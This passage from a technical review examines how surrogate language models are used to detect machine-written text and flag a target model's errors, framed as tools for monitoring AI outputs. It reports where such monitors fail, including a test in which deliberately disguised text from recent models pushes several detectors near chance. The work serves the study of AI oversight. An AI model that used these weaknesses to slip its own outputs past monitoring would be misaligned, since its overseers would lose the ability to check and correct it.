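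The 0.93 shows that a good surrogate exists, but the researchers found it by checking which surrogate gave the right answers. A monitor can't do this with text of unknown origin. The paper also defines the figure in two ways. A table caption describes the best surrogate averaged over all targets, which would be a single model that a monitor could use for every target. The appendix describes an average of the best result for each target, which would require different surrogates for different targets. The best and worst results plotted for each target average about 0.97 and 0.41, which don't quite match the published figures.

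In the nine-by-nine matrix, choosing the best surrogate for each writer in hindsight, excluding the writer itself, gives an average AUROC of 0.89. The best single surrogate, Qwen-3B, averages 0.76 on the other eight models' texts, and the average over all cross-model pairs is 0.72. Most of the benefit of having many surrogates therefore depends on knowing which one to use for each writer.

In their original tests, Bao and colleagues also chose the scoring model with some hindsight, using GPT-Neo after finding that it did better than GPT-2 and GPT-J. They chose from only three models, so this probably raised their results much less.

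A fixed surrogate gives a more realistic picture. Sun and colleagues compared ten surrogates, found that Llama-3-8B was consistently the best, and used it as the baseline for their later experiments. On EvoBench, which contains text from 29 versions of commercial and open models, Fast-DetectGPT with Llama-3-8B had these AUROCs:

| Target family | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.94 |
| Claude | 0.82 |
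| Gemini | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 | 0.80 |
| Qwen | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 |

Text from the target family that includes the surrogate was much easier to detect than text from the other families. Llama 2 text was no easier to detect than Gemini text, even though Llama 2 and the surrogate have the same developer. On text from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, plain log-likelihood scored 0.78, slightly better than Fast-DetectGPT.

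The same surrogate can rank one target's texts correctly and another's backwards. On MAGE, a second collection, Sun and colleagues scored texts by their average log rank under Llama-3-8B. The AUROC was 0.92 for text from Llama models and 0.87 for OpenAI's, but only 0.32 for OPT and 0.23 for EleutherAI's models. Most text from these older models was less predictable under Llama-3-8B than human writing. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.77 for EleutherAI's models but lower it to 0.13 for OpenAI's, so a monitor would need to know which kind of target it had.

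### Are small surrogates better than large ones?

*Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2023), the largest early study of surrogates, suggested using small ones. It tested 23 surrogates, with 70 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on text from 15 other models. Each target model continued the first 20 tokens of 300 human texts from each of two datasets, SQuAD and WritingPrompts. The researchers then scored the texts with DetectGPT's method.

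The best fully trained surrogate was OPT-125M, one of the smaller models in the test. Mireshghallah and colleagues report that its AUROC averaged 0.92 over all the targets, within 0.07 of matched scoring. OPT-6.7B, from the same series but with more than 50 times as many parameters, averaged 0.46. On ChatGPT's text, OPT-125M scored 0.81, OPT-6.7B scored 0.58, and GPT-J scored 0.45.

Sharing a model family or training data with the target model helped only a little. OPT-6.7B detected its own text with an AUROC of 0.91, and the smaller OPT models scored between 0.87 and 0.89 on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, which was also trained on the Pile, scored 0.86, and a GPT-2 model of the same size with different training data scored 0.84.

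Stopping a surrogate's training early also helped. Mireshghallah and colleagues tested Pythia checkpoints saved after 1,000 to 143,000 steps. The fully trained checkpoint was consistently the worst detector, and one of the intermediate checkpoints was the best. The amount of training mattered more for larger models. Pythia-160M checkpoints saved after 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 steps came within 0.05 of matched scoring, closer than OPT-125M did. Some of them seemed to detect GPT-J's text better than GPT-J itself did.

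Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute both findings to how selective the surrogate is. A small or partly trained model has not fitted its training data closely, so it tends to score text from many other models much as it scores its own. A large model predicts human writing better and gives its highest scores to a narrower range of machine text. In their measurements, a surrogate generally gave machine text higher log-likelihood and curvature scores than human text only when the machine text came from a model at least as large as the surrogate. A very small surrogate works on nearly every target because nearly every target is larger.

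The formula for the log-likelihood gap in the second section suggests a similar explanation. Suppose the target is a small model that makes unusual mistakes, and human text has 0.3 nats more entropy per token than the target's text. A small surrogate with a KL divergence of 0.9 nats from the human writer and 0.5 from the target has a gap of 0.3 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.7 nats. A large surrogate might be 0.2 nats from the human writer and 0.6 from the target. Its gap is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.1 nats, so on average it gives human text a higher likelihood than the target's text, which is the wrong order for detection. These numbers are invented, but they show how improving a surrogate's predictions of human text can make it a worse detector.

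This also fits the results on MAGE, where Llama-3-8B ranked text from older and mostly weaker models backwards. Small surrogates had less of an advantage in other tests. Bao and colleagues ran Fast-DetectGPT on GPT-3's text with GPT-J as the sampling model throughout, and the average fell only from 0.88 to 0.85 as the scoring model grew from GPT-2 to GPT-J. On news articles, GPT-2 was the worst of the three scoring models. In the nine-by-nine matrix, the smallest model, GPT-2 XL, has the lowest cross-model average at 0.63, while the two 20-billion-parameter models average 0.69 and 0.75.

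*Glimpse* more directly challenged the advice to use small models. Bao and colleagues compared scoring models on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The results below are all for Fast-DetectGPT on a mixture of news, stories and biomedical answers. The model sizes come from the Fast-DetectGPT and Glimpse papers.

| Scoring model | Parameters | Average, five targets | GPT-4's text | Gemini's text |
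|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J and GPT-Neo | 6 and 2.7 billion | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Babbage | 1.3 billion | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Davinci | 175 billion | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4 | not public | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

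Bao and colleagues conclude that large models can detect text from many different sources, and do so better than small ones. But most of the models in the table differ in more than size. The four OpenAI models at the bottom used distributions that Glimpse estimated from a few top probabilities, while the open models used their full distributions. GPT-4 also received a different prompt from the other scoring models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had chat training, and both scored some text from their own model families.

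Babbage and Davinci offer the fairest test of size because they belong to the same OpenAI series and used the same estimation method. Davinci has about 135 times as many parameters, but its average is only about 0.02 higher. The two did equally well on ChatGPT's text, and Davinci's largest gain was on Gemini's. GPT-3.5 improved on Davinci by another 0.02 with the same listed number of parameters, so size can't explain that gain.

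A close match between scorer and target mattered less than we might expect. On ChatGPT's text, GPT-3.5 scored 0.977 and the much smaller Babbage scored 0.976. Matching seemed to help on GPT-4's text, where GPT-4 itself had the best score, 0.96. On Gemini's text, the best scorer was GPT-3.5, which a different company developed.

The poor results for newer open models are more surprising. Llama-3-8B is far more capable than GPT-J and GPT-Neo, but its average is 0.12 lower. The comparison is confounded because Llama-3-8B did both the sampling and the scoring. That probably isn't the whole reason for the gap, since GPT-J alone did about as well as GPT-J and GPT-Neo together on GPT-3's text and on paraphrased text from ChatGPT. Even GPT-Neo's plain log-likelihood averaged 0.84 on the five targets, better than Llama-3-8B's curvature score.

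Newer open models may predict human writing so well that it no longer stands out from machine text, as Mireshghallah and colleagues' explanation would suggest. But they also differ from GPT-J in their training data and later training, and separating these causes would require surrogates that differ in only one of these respects. Mireshghallah and colleagues did this with the partly trained Pythia models, but only for small models, older targets and DetectGPT. For now, neither a surrogate's size nor its general ability reliably predicts how well it will detect a commercial model's text.

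### Tests on newer models

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Global Scalars*, tested a surrogate with only half a billion parameters, Qwen2-0.5B, on MIRAGE. The collection has texts from 17 models, 13 of them proprietary. In one task the models write new text after a human opening, and in the others they polish or rewrite human text. Untrained scores from Qwen2-0.5B did poorly, but a detector called NeuroStat, which Li and colleagues built by training the same model, did very well:

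| Method with Qwen2-0.5B | New text | Polished text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| NeuroStat without probabilities | 0.979 | 0.899 | 0.892 |
| NeuroStat | 0.996 | 0.958 | 0.949 |

Qwen2-0.5B was not a good surrogate for untrained scores, despite its small size. The low results for polished and rewritten text may not be due to the surrogate, because polishing can keep much of the human writer's wording. On new text, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.78 with Qwen2-0.5B, well below the 0.96 it reached with GPT-J and GPT-Neo on ChatGPT's text in 2023. The targets, subjects and surrogates all differ, so it is unclear whether newer models are harder to detect or Qwen2-0.5B is a worse surrogate.

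NeuroStat's success doesn't show that Qwen2-0.5B's original probabilities resemble those of the targets, because Li and colleagues changed the model's probabilities by training all of it on 500 human texts and machine-polished versions of them. NeuroStat also uses the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its predictions, and these carry information about style and meaning. A classifier that used only the hidden states scored 0.979 on new text. Adding the token probabilities and related features raised the score by 0.017, and by about 0.06 for polished and rewritten text.

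Li and colleagues also tested text from six more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked the models to disguise or alter the text in 36 ways, such as swapping synonyms or translating it through several languages. The AUROC was 0.46 for Fast-DetectGPT, 0.49 for Binoculars and 0.83 for NeuroStat. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, NeuroStat caught 58 per cent of the machine texts and Fast-DetectGPT caught 7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing.

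Every machine text in this test involved some attempt at disguise, so the results don't show how well the untrained scores would do on ordinary output from the same models. Li and colleagues report a gap of only 3 to 7 points of AUROC between open and closed targets, which is encouraging for monitors of closed models. That gap doesn't measure the accuracy lost by using a surrogate, because Qwen2-0.5B wrote none of the texts and was therefore a surrogate for the open targets too.

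## Can a surrogate be brought closer to its target?

Fitting a surrogate to its target often makes it a much better detector, but better detection doesn't prove that its probabilities have come close to the target's. Some methods use text from the target to change the surrogate's probabilities. Others estimate the hidden part of a commercial model's distribution, or pick the most suitable surrogate for each text.

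### Fine-tuning on the target's text

*DALD* describes the most direct method, which is to train the surrogate on text that the target wrote:

1. Collect up to 5,000 of the target's responses, with their prompts. For ChatGPT and GPT-4, these came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with the two models. For Claude 3, the researchers sent WildChat prompts to the model and kept its answers.
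2. Train the surrogate to predict each token of a response from the prompt and the tokens before it. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a small set of added weights, a technique known as LoRA.
3. Run a detector such as Fast-DetectGPT with the tuned surrogate.

In principle, training the surrogate on the target's text reduces the KL divergence between them. The training loss is the surrogate's average surprisal on that text, which is the target's entropy plus the KL divergence. Training the surrogate can't change the target's entropy, so if the loss falls on new text from the target, the KL divergence has fallen by the same amount. A lower loss on the training texts alone might only mean that the surrogate has memorised them.

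Detection improved greatly when the surrogate was Llama-2-7B. These are AUROCs for Fast-DetectGPT:

| Text | Untuned surrogate | Tuned surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news | 0.707 | 0.995 |
| GPT-4, stories | 0.930 | 0.998 |
| GPT-4, biomedical answers | 0.800 | 0.979 |
| ChatGPT, biomedical answers | 0.905 | 0.985 |

Tuning the surrogate took less than ten minutes on four graphics cards, and accuracy levelled off at about 2,000 examples. Tuning also helped with unusual kinds of text. On program code written by GPT-4, the AUROC was 0.91 with the tuned surrogate and 0.68 with ordinary Fast-DetectGPT.

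How much tuning helps depends on the surrogate. On Claude 3's text, tuning raised the average AUROC from 0.87 to 0.97 for Llama-3-8B and from 0.91 to 0.97 for Llama-2-7B. GPT-Neo, the best of the three before tuning, improved only from 0.939 to 0.945. Tuning may therefore help newer surrogates most, since they tend to be poor detectors without it.

### Completing a commercial model's distribution

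Glimpse uses a commercial model as the scoring model, ideally the target itself or a close relative. It needs an interface that returns the probability of every token in a submitted text and of a few top alternatives. Most leading models no longer offer such an interface. The token probabilities give the text's log-likelihood exactly. The curvature score also requires a mean and a standard deviation over the whole vocabulary, which Bao and colleagues calculate by estimating the probabilities that the interface doesn't return.

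The guess can ignore which token has which probability, because the mean and standard deviation depend only on the list of values. In the simplest version, the known top K probabilities stay as they are, and each later one is a fixed fraction λ of the one before:

p(k) = p(K) × λ^(k−K), for ranks k from K + 1 to M

By default, K is 5 and the list ends at M = 1,000. The probabilities have to add up to 1, which determines λ. If p_rest is the probability left over after the top K, and the list is long enough for its end not to matter, then:

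λ ≈ p_rest / (p(K) + p_rest)

If the end of the list does matter, the program corrects λ in repeated small steps.

In the first section's example, "Joe", "Biden" and "Donald" had probabilities of 0.37, 0.24 and 0.11, which leaves 0.28 for the other tokens. With K = 3, λ is 0.28 / 0.39, or about 0.72, and the next three probabilities are 0.079, 0.057 and 0.041. The completed distribution has an entropy of 1.90 nats, but this depends heavily on the guess about the unknown probabilities. Setting them all to zero would give 0.95 nats, while spreading the 0.28 evenly over 1,000 tokens would give 3.24.

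Completing the distribution also improved detection. With GPT-3.5 as the scoring model, Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC was 0.931 when Bao and colleagues set the unknown probabilities to zero and 0.963 when they used the geometric version.

Bao and colleagues also tried a curve based on word frequencies and a small neural network trained on GPT-Neo's distributions. They tested all three versions on GPT-Neo itself, whose full distribution is available. The geometric version had the highest KL divergence from the real distribution and the neural network had the lowest, but the geometric version detected GPT-4's news articles at least as well as the others.

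Within each version in this test, curvature and log-rank scores became less accurate as KL divergence grew, but the plain rank score became more accurate. The plain rank score also did better with estimated distributions than with the real one, so the most faithful estimate of a distribution doesn't necessarily make the best detector.

### Retrieving words from stored text

kNNProxy, the method of Wong and colleagues, keeps the surrogate's weights unchanged and looks up what the target wrote in similar contexts:

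1. Run a collection of the target's text through the surrogate. At each position, store the surrogate's hidden state, which represents the text so far, together with the token that came next.
2. Run the suspicious text through the same surrogate. At each position, find the *k* stored states nearest to the current one.
3. Give nearer neighbours more weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The retrieved probability of a token is the total weight of the neighbours that it followed.
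4. Mix the two distributions. If the mixing weight is *w*, the final probability is *w* times the surrogate's plus (1 − *w*) times the retrieved one.

Suppose the text so far is "Exercise plays a", and the surrogate gives "big" a probability of 0.20 and "crucial" 0.05. Three neighbours with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 continue with "crucial", "vital" and "crucial", so the retrieved probability is 0.7 for "crucial" and zero for "big". Mixing the two distributions equally (*w* = 0.5) raises "crucial" to 0.375 and lowers "big" to 0.10. A writer who chose "big" now looks less like the target, although at this *w* no word's log-probability can fall by more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

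Wong and colleagues adjust *k* and *w* at each position, relying more on retrieval where the neighbours are close and numerous. They also raise every log-probability below −7.5 to −7.5, which limits how much any one token can count. In their tests of these settings, the AUROC was 0.810 without retrieval, 0.911 with it, and 0.943 with both retrieval and the limit. About a quarter of the improvement therefore came from the limit, which does not bring the surrogate closer to the target.

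Larger stores worked better. Wong and colleagues first tried stores much smaller than the full one, which had about six million entries. With 10,000 entries, the AUROC was 0.879.

The method did best when its store was built from texts similar to the test texts. On DetectRL, a collection that includes paraphrased and deliberately altered machine text, it raised Fast-DetectGPT's average AUROC across four subjects from 0.58 to 0.99. But the store was built from the same collection's training texts, and most monitors can't expect to have such a close match.

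In a harder test, the store held text from one target, and the detector had to recognise text from three others. The average F1 score, which combines the share of machine texts caught with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 0.33 to 0.78. For Binoculars, it rose from 0.74 to 0.91.

The store and the test text can also cover different subjects. Wong and colleagues tried keeping a separate store for each subject and sending each text to the most similar one. This added almost nothing when no store covered the text's own subject. Binoculars averaged an F1 of 0.911, compared with 0.909 with a single store on another subject.

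### Choosing a surrogate for each text

DetectRouter, from Sun and colleagues, doesn't change any surrogate's probabilities. It picks one surrogate for each text from a pool of ten open models. An encoder turns the text into a vector, and the system compares this vector with ten reference vectors, called prototypes, for each surrogate. The surrogate with the nearest prototype scores the text. Training has two stages:

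1. The models in the pool write, polish and rewrite 30,000 texts. The encoder and prototypes learn to place each text near a prototype of the model that produced it.
2. The surrogates score texts from MIRAGE, most of which come from proprietary models. The encoder learns to place each text nearest to the surrogates that gave it the highest machine scores, while a penalty keeps the prototypes near their earlier positions.

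On EvoBench, routing improved all the scores that Sun and colleagues tried, including these four:

| Score | AUROC with Llama-3-8B for every text | AUROC with routing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.774 | 0.816 |
| Logarithm of rank | 0.754 | 0.826 |
| Entropy | 0.375 | 0.897 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.810 | 0.909 |

Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose most on text from commercial models. It rose from 0.75 to 0.94 on GPT-4o's text, for example, but only from 0.80 to 0.81 on Llama 2's.

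Sun and colleagues describe routing as a way to find the surrogate with the smallest KL divergence from the target, but their system never measures that divergence. The first training stage comes nearest to this aim, because it teaches the router which model in the pool a text resembles. On EvoBench, that stage alone gave an AUROC of 0.729, worse than using Llama-3-8B as a fixed surrogate for every text. The second stage alone, which trains on detection scores, gave 0.874. On MAGE, each stage alone beat the fixed surrogate, so choosing a surrogate by resemblance helps in some cases.

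The entropy result suggests that the router, at least on EvoBench, may be working partly as a trained classifier of human and machine text. Entropy and curvature are very different scores, but after routing, their AUROCs on EvoBench were within about 0.02 of each other for every family of targets. On MAGE they stayed far apart for some families, such as 0.42 and 0.90 for text from GLM models. On EvoBench, the router may be sending human and machine texts to different surrogates whose typical scores differ. The choice of surrogate would then do much to show whether a text was human or machine before either score was computed.

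Sun and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the second-stage data. The best one used the internal representations of DeepSeek-7B and had AUROCs of 0.793 on EvoBench and 0.776 on MAGE. DetectRouter was clearly better on EvoBench, at 0.909, but almost the same on MAGE, at 0.779.

### A comparison on eight commercial models

Wong and colleagues compared DALD, Glimpse and kNNProxy on text from eight proprietary models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The texts were news articles, stories, biomedical answers and research papers. These are the average AUROCs:

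| Detector and fitting method | Scoring models | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT, no fitting | GPT-J and GPT-Neo | 0.893 |
| Fast-DetectGPT with DALD | Llama-2-7B, original and tuned | 0.923 |
| Fast-DetectGPT with Glimpse | Davinci | 0.930 |
| Fast-DetectGPT with kNNProxy | Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct | 0.954 |
| Binoculars, no fitting | Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct | 0.974 |
| Binoculars with DALD | Llama-2-7B, original and tuned | 0.866 |
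| Binoculars with kNNProxy | Falcon-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct | 0.990 |

Binoculars without fitting beat every fitted version of Fast-DetectGPT, so the choice of detector and base models mattered more than fitting the surrogate. Wong and colleagues, who developed kNNProxy, ran the whole comparison, and the base models differ between most of the rows.

The two Binoculars rows that use the Falcon models give the cleanest comparison. Adding kNNProxy cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 2.6 to 1.0 per cent, though the limit on very unlikely tokens may account for some of that. The fall to 0.866 with DALD could be due to the fine-tuning or to the switch from Falcon to Llama. The table has no result for Binoculars with two unfitted Llama models, which would help separate the two causes.

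kNNProxy's lead over DALD also seems to depend on the base model. In a separate test on five of the eight targets, Wong and colleagues ran kNNProxy with Llama-2-7B, and it averaged an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.939 for DALD. With GPT-Neo as the base model, kNNProxy reached 0.941, up from 0.906 for unfitted GPT-J and GPT-Neo. These results suggest that retrieval helps, but not that it works better than fine-tuning.

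DALD did worse in Wong and colleagues' tests than in its own. On GPT-4's text, *DALD* reports results that average 0.991 over news, stories and biomedical answers. Wong and colleagues used the tuned model that DALD's developers had released and got 0.899 on the same three kinds of text. They paired it with the original Llama-2-7B, which may explain part of the difference.

### What the theorems prove

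DALD's theorem applies to the second section's example, a 200-token text with a gap of 3 between machine and human scores, only if the KL divergence is below about four millionths of a nat per token. *DALD* assumes without proof that fine-tuning can get the surrogate this close. Its assumption is that the KL divergence falls below any chosen level ε, for almost every context, once the number of training samples exceeds the order of 1/ε². The paper describes this assumption as "taking quite a liberty". A small surrogate might never imitate a much larger target that well, however many samples it is trained on.

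The theorem's sample-size condition is backwards. As printed, the required number of samples grows with a polynomial in the score gap divided by the text length, so a smaller gap or a longer text would need fewer samples, although both make the guarantee harder to meet. The proof implies that both need more. Ignoring constants, reducing the divergence to four millionths of a nat per token would take about 50 billion samples, and doubling the text length to 400 tokens would multiply that number by about 24. At the same rate, DALD's 5,000 samples would reduce the divergence to 0.014 nats per token, which is more than 3,000 times too high.

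The proof also leaves out the standard deviation in the curvature score's denominator. Suppose the target and the surrogate give a text the same numerator, 60 nats, but their standard deviations are 20 and 15. The scores are then 3 and 4. For a gap of 3, the theorem limits the difference between the scores to 1, so the difference in standard deviations alone would reach that limit.

kNNProxy has a theorem about the distance between the target's distribution and the retrieved one, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Wong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

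distance ≤ L × r + V √( log(2V/δ) / (2k_eff) )

The first term accounts for differences between the neighbours' contexts and the current one. *r* is the neighbours' average distance from the current context in the surrogate's hidden space, and *L* measures how quickly the target's predictions change across that space. The second term accounts for chance variation in which tokens followed the stored contexts. *V* is the vocabulary size, and *k_eff* is the effective number of neighbours, which is smaller than *k* when a few neighbours have most of the weight.

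For a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, 1,000 effective neighbours and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 5,600. The distance cannot exceed 2, because each distribution sums to 1, so the bound gives no information. Reducing the second term to 2 would take nearly 8 billion neighbours, over a thousand times more than the store contains.

The bound is loose because the proof splits the allowed error equally among all 65,000 tokens, most of which have almost no chance of coming next. A standard argument bounds the chance error much more tightly. If only S different tokens could follow the retrieved contexts, this error averages at most √(S/k_eff), which is 0.14 for 20 possible tokens and 1,000 neighbours. Retrieval may therefore be accurate where few continuations are plausible, though the published theorem doesn't establish this.

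Even a tighter bound would not apply to the distribution the detector uses, which mixes the retrieved probabilities with the surrogate's. With equal weights, up to half of the surrogate's original error could remain. The theorem also assumes that the target produced the stored tokens. In the comparison on eight models, the store held GPT-4's responses, so the theorem can't explain the improvement on text from Claude or Gemini.

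### Closer to the target, or to chatbots in general?

A surrogate tuned on one chatbot can detect another almost as well as a surrogate tuned on the right one. *DALD* compares Llama-2-7B models tuned on GPT-4's text and on Claude 3's, and tests both on Claude 3:

| Claude 3's text | Tuned on GPT-4 | Tuned on Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Stories | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Biomedical answers | 0.988 | 0.994 |

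Even the largest difference, on biomedical answers, may be noise. Elsewhere, the paper gives AUROCs of both 0.963 and 0.942 for tuned Llama-2-7B on Claude's biomedical answers, a larger gap than the one from changing the training text.

*DALD* concludes that current closed models have similar distributions. Alternatively, tuning may teach the surrogate a general chatbot style, such as tidy explanations and stock words, and little about any one model. The two explanations overlap, because a shared style is part of each model's distribution, and learning it would bring the surrogate somewhat closer to all of them. The difference matters when a monitor has to estimate how probable an output was for its own target. Learning a general style might help the surrogate predict "crucial" in an essay on exercise, but not one agent's habit of checking a file before deleting it.

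Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, seems to leave a recognisable mark. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) finds that when base models and their post-trained versions are given the same human-written openings, AI-text detectors flag the post-trained versions more often. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports a similar difference among eight variants of a model. A detector trained on text from all eight was 97.3 per cent accurate on text from the base version and 100 per cent accurate on text from versions trained on human preferences or for reasoning. The detector's high accuracy on the base version shows that machine text has detectable features besides an assistant's style.

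Results from kNNProxy also suggest that a surrogate's own training matters. With a store of GPT-4's text, Falcon-7B-Instruct had an average AUROC of 0.953 over five targets, while its base model, Falcon-7B, had 0.836. Both could look up the same text, so the instruct model's training must have helped. Binoculars includes Falcon-7B-Instruct by default, which may be one reason Binoculars does so well without fitting.

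Wong and colleagues also varied the source of the stored text. On text from Claude 3 Opus, the AUROC was 0.975 with GPT-4's text in the store and 0.937 with Claude's. If the method mainly captured the target's own choices, Claude's text should have worked better. But the stores may have differed in size and quality, and the stored Claude text may have come from an older version of Claude, so this is only moderate evidence that the method captures a more general style.

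Fitting also appears to pick up differences between models. Wong and colleagues built a separate store for each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2, scored each text with all four versions of the surrogate, and attributed it to the model whose version gave the highest likelihood. This was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. A surrogate that had learned only a general style couldn't have done this. But the attribution is correct whenever the right model's version gives the highest likelihood, and all four likelihoods could still be far from the target's own.

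Fitting can even improve detection while making the target's text less likely. Wong and colleagues show one example, a pair of answers to a question about health care in Kenya. These are the average log-likelihoods per token under Falcon-7B:

| Answer | Without kNNProxy | With kNNProxy |
|---|---|---|
| Human | −2.660 | −3.349 |
| GPT-4 | −2.705 | −2.994 |

At first the surrogate gave the human answer a slightly higher likelihood than GPT-4's answer, but a detector needs GPT-4's to be higher. Retrieval lowered both likelihoods but lowered the human answer's more, which corrected the order. If GPT-4's text usually lost as much likelihood as this answer did, the surrogate's KL divergence from GPT-4 would have risen by about 0.29 nats per token. One answer can't establish an average, but it shows why higher detection accuracy is poor evidence that the surrogate's probabilities are closer to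 GPT-4's.

In *DetectAnyLLM*, Fu, Guo and Li (2025) train the surrogate to detect machine text rather than to imitate the target. They argue that a detector need not remain a good language model, and their training pushes the curvature score of human text towards zero and that of machine text towards a chosen positive value. An earlier method, ImBD, trained the surrogate to prefer machine text but penalised it for moving away from its original probabilities. Fu and colleagues drop that penalty. With the same training data and base model, they report closing more than 70 per cent of the remaining gap to a perfect score.

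The penalty kept the surrogate close to its own starting point, not to the target, so removing it doesn't directly test whether imitating the target helps. The result does show that a surrogate can become a better detector even when its training doesn't reward predicting text accurately. After such training, the surrogate's outputs still add up to 1 at each position, but a monitor would have no reason to treat them as estimates of the target's probabilities.

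A monitor can check whether fitting has brought a surrogate closer to its target, even when the target is closed. The monitor collects prompts and target responses that were not used in the fitting, then scores the responses with both the original and the fitted surrogate. Any fall in average surprise is a fall in KL divergence. Scoring the same responses with a surrogate fitted to a different chatbot then shows how much of the fall comes from general chatbot style and how much is specific to the target.

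Suppose the average surprise is 2.0 nats per token for the original surrogate, 1.7 after fitting to another chatbot and 1.6 after fitting to the target. Fitting to any similar chatbot would then give three quarters of the improvement, and the target's own text would add only 0.1 nats. The monitor could still not determine how much of the remaining 1.6 nats was divergence.

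## Can a surrogate's probabilities show when the target is wrong?

A surrogate's probabilities can help a monitor find the target's errors, but the signal is weaker than in the best results for detecting machine-written text. Most published AUROCs are between 0.6 and 0.8. AUROC here is the chance that a score ranks a random correct answer as more trustworthy than a random wrong one. The surrogate closest to the target is not always the best choice, because a perfect copy would give high probability to the target's confident errors.

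### Borrowing another model's confidence

In 2023, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 didn't return probabilities, but users could ask them to state how confident they were. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, tested whether another model's probabilities would give a better estimate. Their procedure was:

1. The target answers a multiple-choice question and states a confidence between 0 and 1.
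2. The surrogate, usually Llama 2 70B, answers the same question independently.
3. The probability that the surrogate gives to its own answer becomes the confidence in the target's answer.

The confidence score is the probability the surrogate gives its own answer, even when the target answers differently. If Llama 2 chooses option B with probability 0.9 and GPT-4 chooses C, C still gets a confidence of 0.9. The score therefore measures how hard the question is for Llama 2, not whether the two models agree.

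Shrivastava and colleagues also mixed the two confidences:

confidence = (1 − α) × target's stated confidence + α × surrogate's confidence

The best value of α was 0.4 for GPT-4 and 0.6 for Claude. Mixing helps because stated confidences are coarse. GPT-4 stated 0.9 for half of the questions and used only eight different values, while Llama 2's probabilities took 1,456 values. Suppose GPT-4 states 0.9 for two answers, and Llama 2's confidence is 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second. With α = 0.4, the mixed confidences are 0.86 and 0.70, so a monitor can tell the two answers apart.

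The tests used up to 250 questions from each of 12 datasets, including medicine, law, physics and common sense. These are the averages for GPT-4:

| Source of the confidence | AUC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's statement | 80.5% | 0.650 |
| Llama 2 | 82.1% | 0.657 |
| GPT-4's statement, with Llama 2 breaking ties | 83.0% | 0.692 |
| Mixture of the two | 83.4% | 0.699 |
| GPT-4's statements over repeated samples | 82.8% | 0.719 |
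| Mixture of Llama 2 and the repeated samples | 84.6% | 0.741 |

AUC is the average of the accuracies for the most confident 1 per cent of answers, the most confident 2 per cent and so on up to 100 per cent. It is a different measure from AUROC. If the target gets three of four questions right and the wrong answer ranks last in confidence, the accuracies for the top one, two, three and four answers are 1, 1, 1 and 0.75, which average 0.94. If the wrong answer ranks first, the average is 0.48. Random confidences would give 0.75 on average, the same as the target's accuracy.

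GPT-4 answered 73.5 per cent of the questions correctly, so random confidences would have an AUC of 73.5 per cent. A perfect ranking would reach about 95 per cent, given GPT-4's accuracy on each dataset. GPT-4's stated confidence therefore achieves about a third of the possible improvement over random confidences, and the best combination achieves about half. Much of the gain comes from repeated sampling, which reached 82.8 per cent without a surrogate.

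Llama 2's probabilities had a higher AUC than GPT-4's stated confidence on 9 of the 12 datasets, but the two had almost the same average AUROC. The probabilities were more useful for GPT-3.5, whose stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Using Llama 2's probabilities instead of stated confidence raised the AUROC from 0.51 to 0.71 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.64 to 0.67 for Claude.

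### Which errors two models share

Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a surrogate's confidence can indicate when the target is wrong because the same questions are hard for both models. Across questions, the correlation between GPT-4's correctness and Llama 2 70B's was 0.39. It was 0.19 with the smaller Llama 2 13B, which was also a weaker surrogate.

If the correlation of 0.39 applies to all the questions taken together, it implies roughly these numbers for every 1,000 questions:

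| | Llama 2 70B right | Llama 2 70B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 right | 517 | 218 |
| GPT-4 wrong | 71 | 194 |

GPT-4 is wrong on 47 per cent of the questions that Llama 2 gets wrong, but on only 12 per cent of those that Llama 2 gets right. Llama 2's errors are therefore a useful warning that GPT-4 may be wrong too. But even a monitor that flagged exactly the questions Llama 2 gets wrong would miss 71 of GPT-4's 265 errors and wrongly flag 218 of its 735 correct answers.

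A surrogate's confidence misses errors that only the target makes, because the surrogate can answer those questions easily and its confidence stays high whatever the target answers. It gives false alarms on questions that only the target can answer, and these should become more common as the target gets stronger relative to the surrogate. Consistent with this, Llama 2's confidence predicted whether answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.74 for its own answers, 0.71 for GPT-3.5's, 0.67 for Claude's and 0.66 for GPT-4's.

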